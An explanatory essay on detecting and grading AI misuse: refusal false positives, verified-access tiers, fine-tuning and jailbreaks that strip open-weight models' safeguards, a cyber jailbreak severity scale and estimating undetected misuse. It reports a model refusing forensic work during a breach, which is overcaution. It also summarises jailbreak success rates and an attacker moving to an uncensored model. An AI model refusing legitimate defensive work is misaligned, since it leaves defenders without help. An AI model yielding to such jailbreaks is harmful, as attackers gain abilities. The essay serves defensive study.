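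If the update let no additional harmful requests through, then at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms, so the old system's precision was at most 15%. Precision that low is roughly to be expected when harmful requests are rare. Switching to a weaker model does less damage than refusing outright, but a researcher who chose Fable 5 for its ability still doesn't get the ability they paid for.

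Refusals can do more harm to security workers. In July 2026, while Hugging Face was dealing with a breach, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty", since attackers can meanwhile use models with no restrictions. The case shows that false positives can themselves harm security. It is only indirect evidence about detectors, because the refusal could have come from either refusal training or a separate classifier.

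Talos has documented models that helped attackers and a model that refused a defender. Moving a threshold can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other, so a provider that wants to reduce both needs more information. Under verified access, the provider gets some of this information by checking users' identity or employer, and it gives the users it has verified more help than everyone else.

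Anthropic took this approach in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It later publicly released Fable 5, which it describes as the same underlying model as its newer Mythos version. OpenAI divided access to Astra similarly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version supports defensive tasks, but OpenAI restricts the more powerful cyber tools. A group of testers got advanced access first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend it to more defenders.

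Information about users can help separate attackers from honest people even when their requests are identical. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 200 of them are attackers. Blocking everyone stops the 200 attackers but also refuses 9,800 honest people. Now suppose that 90% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers can pass an identity check. Answering only verified users stops 190 attackers (a 95% detection rate) and refuses 980 honest people (a 10% false positive rate).

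Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed much the same arrangement for biology in 2024, with passports and a separate model. Its weakness in cybersecurity is that a verified professional may still attack a system without permission. The Brazilian operator might well have passed an identity check. Verification also favours people whose employers can vouch for them over independent researchers and students. Providers would still have to monitor verified accounts, and also watch for people who steal or buy them.

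### Models without a monitor

All of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the filters, probes and account records. Only refusal training comes with the model, and further training on a fairly small set of examples can undo it, making the model comply with harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found this weakness in an open-weight DeepSeek model, and in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could retrain through the companies' own services.

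Attackers may not need to retrain a model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every plainly worded request, but under three simple kinds of jailbreak, 98% to 100% of attacks succeeded in every domain. The jailbreaks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of effort, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

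Somebody had already posted one of the three attacks on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. An attack-specific detector would probably have caught it with little effort, and a judge of content might have too, since the model itself recognised every plain request as harmful. DeepSeek could still add such a detector to its official service, through which Struppek and colleagues tested the model, but it can't add one to downloaded copies or repair the model's refusals in them.

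In one of the Talos cases, a model's safeguards worked but only delayed the attacker. The attacker, a Spanish speaker, spent a long time trying to persuade a restricted model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one break-in, the attacker's agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

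A monitor on a closed model therefore mainly restricts access to abilities that unmonitored models lack. It does little to prevent an attack that an open model could design equally well. In the subtitle of its leaderboard announcement, FAR.AI similarly calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". As open models improve, a provider has to keep checking which of its blocks still withhold help that users couldn't get elsewhere.

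### Grading the consequences

The same question affects how seriously to take a jailbreak. The scale the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 accounts for this by grading capability gain alongside scope and ease of use. Ferreira likens the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

Anthropic has published a draft scale of its own, for cyber jailbreaks only, which explains in more detail how such grading could work. It scores four things:

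- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

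Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one missed CJS-3 jailbreak matters as much as 25 missed CJS-1 jailbreaks. Two detectors that each catch 90 out of 100 jailbreaks could then differ greatly in value, depending on which ten they miss. None of the benchmarks discussed earlier weights its detection rate by severity.

Adding the scores can rank a weak jailbreak above a devastating one. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a weak jailbreak that is broad, easy and public could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret one that gives experts a devastating but narrow ability could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Anthropic deals with this by letting assessors raise a level but never lower it, for example when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, so the hardest cases still depend on judgement.

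That judgement can have large consequences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that days after Fable 5 launched, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model. Anthropic says it wants a scale partly so that developers and governments can discuss risks in the same terms. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to grade them low, so the scale would be more useful if outsiders applied it too. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If it is using "critical" as its draft scale does, that statement does not rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3.

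### Misuse that nobody detected

A company can't calculate a detection rate from its misuse reports, because they can't show how many harmful cases it missed. If a company bans 500 accounts for cybercrime, it may have caught nearly all the criminals on its service or one in a hundred. A rise to 1,000 bans the next year could mean more crime, a better detector or more investigators.

Cases that outsiders find offer a way to estimate the missing number. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry the mark. A provider could do the same with recovered logs. If it flagged *n*₁ malicious accounts, outsiders independently found *n*₂, and *m* accounts are on both lists, the estimated total is

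*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a provider has flagged 500 accounts, and logs from exposed servers identify 40 accounts, 10 of which the provider had already flagged. Its estimated detection rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The estimated total is therefore 2,000 accounts, which means the provider missed an estimated 1,500.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attacker more likely to be on the other. But careless attackers are probably more likely both to leave their files exposed and to trip monitors, in which case the true detection rate would be lower than 25%. Providers and investigators would also have to share account details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies already exchange information about jailbreaks and possible threat actors, so part of this arrangement exists.

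The Talos logs alone can't fill the gap. Talos studied people who used AI heavily and were careless with their files, and someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. The files also come from the attackers, so they record refusals the attackers saw but not silent flags that led a provider to investigate weeks later. Talos's conclusion that guardrails gave little protection is therefore well supported for refusals during a session, but much less so for monitoring afterwards.

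Providers also cannot tell from a ban how much harm it prevented. A banned user may abandon the attack, open another account or continue with an uncensored model, where the provider cannot see them.
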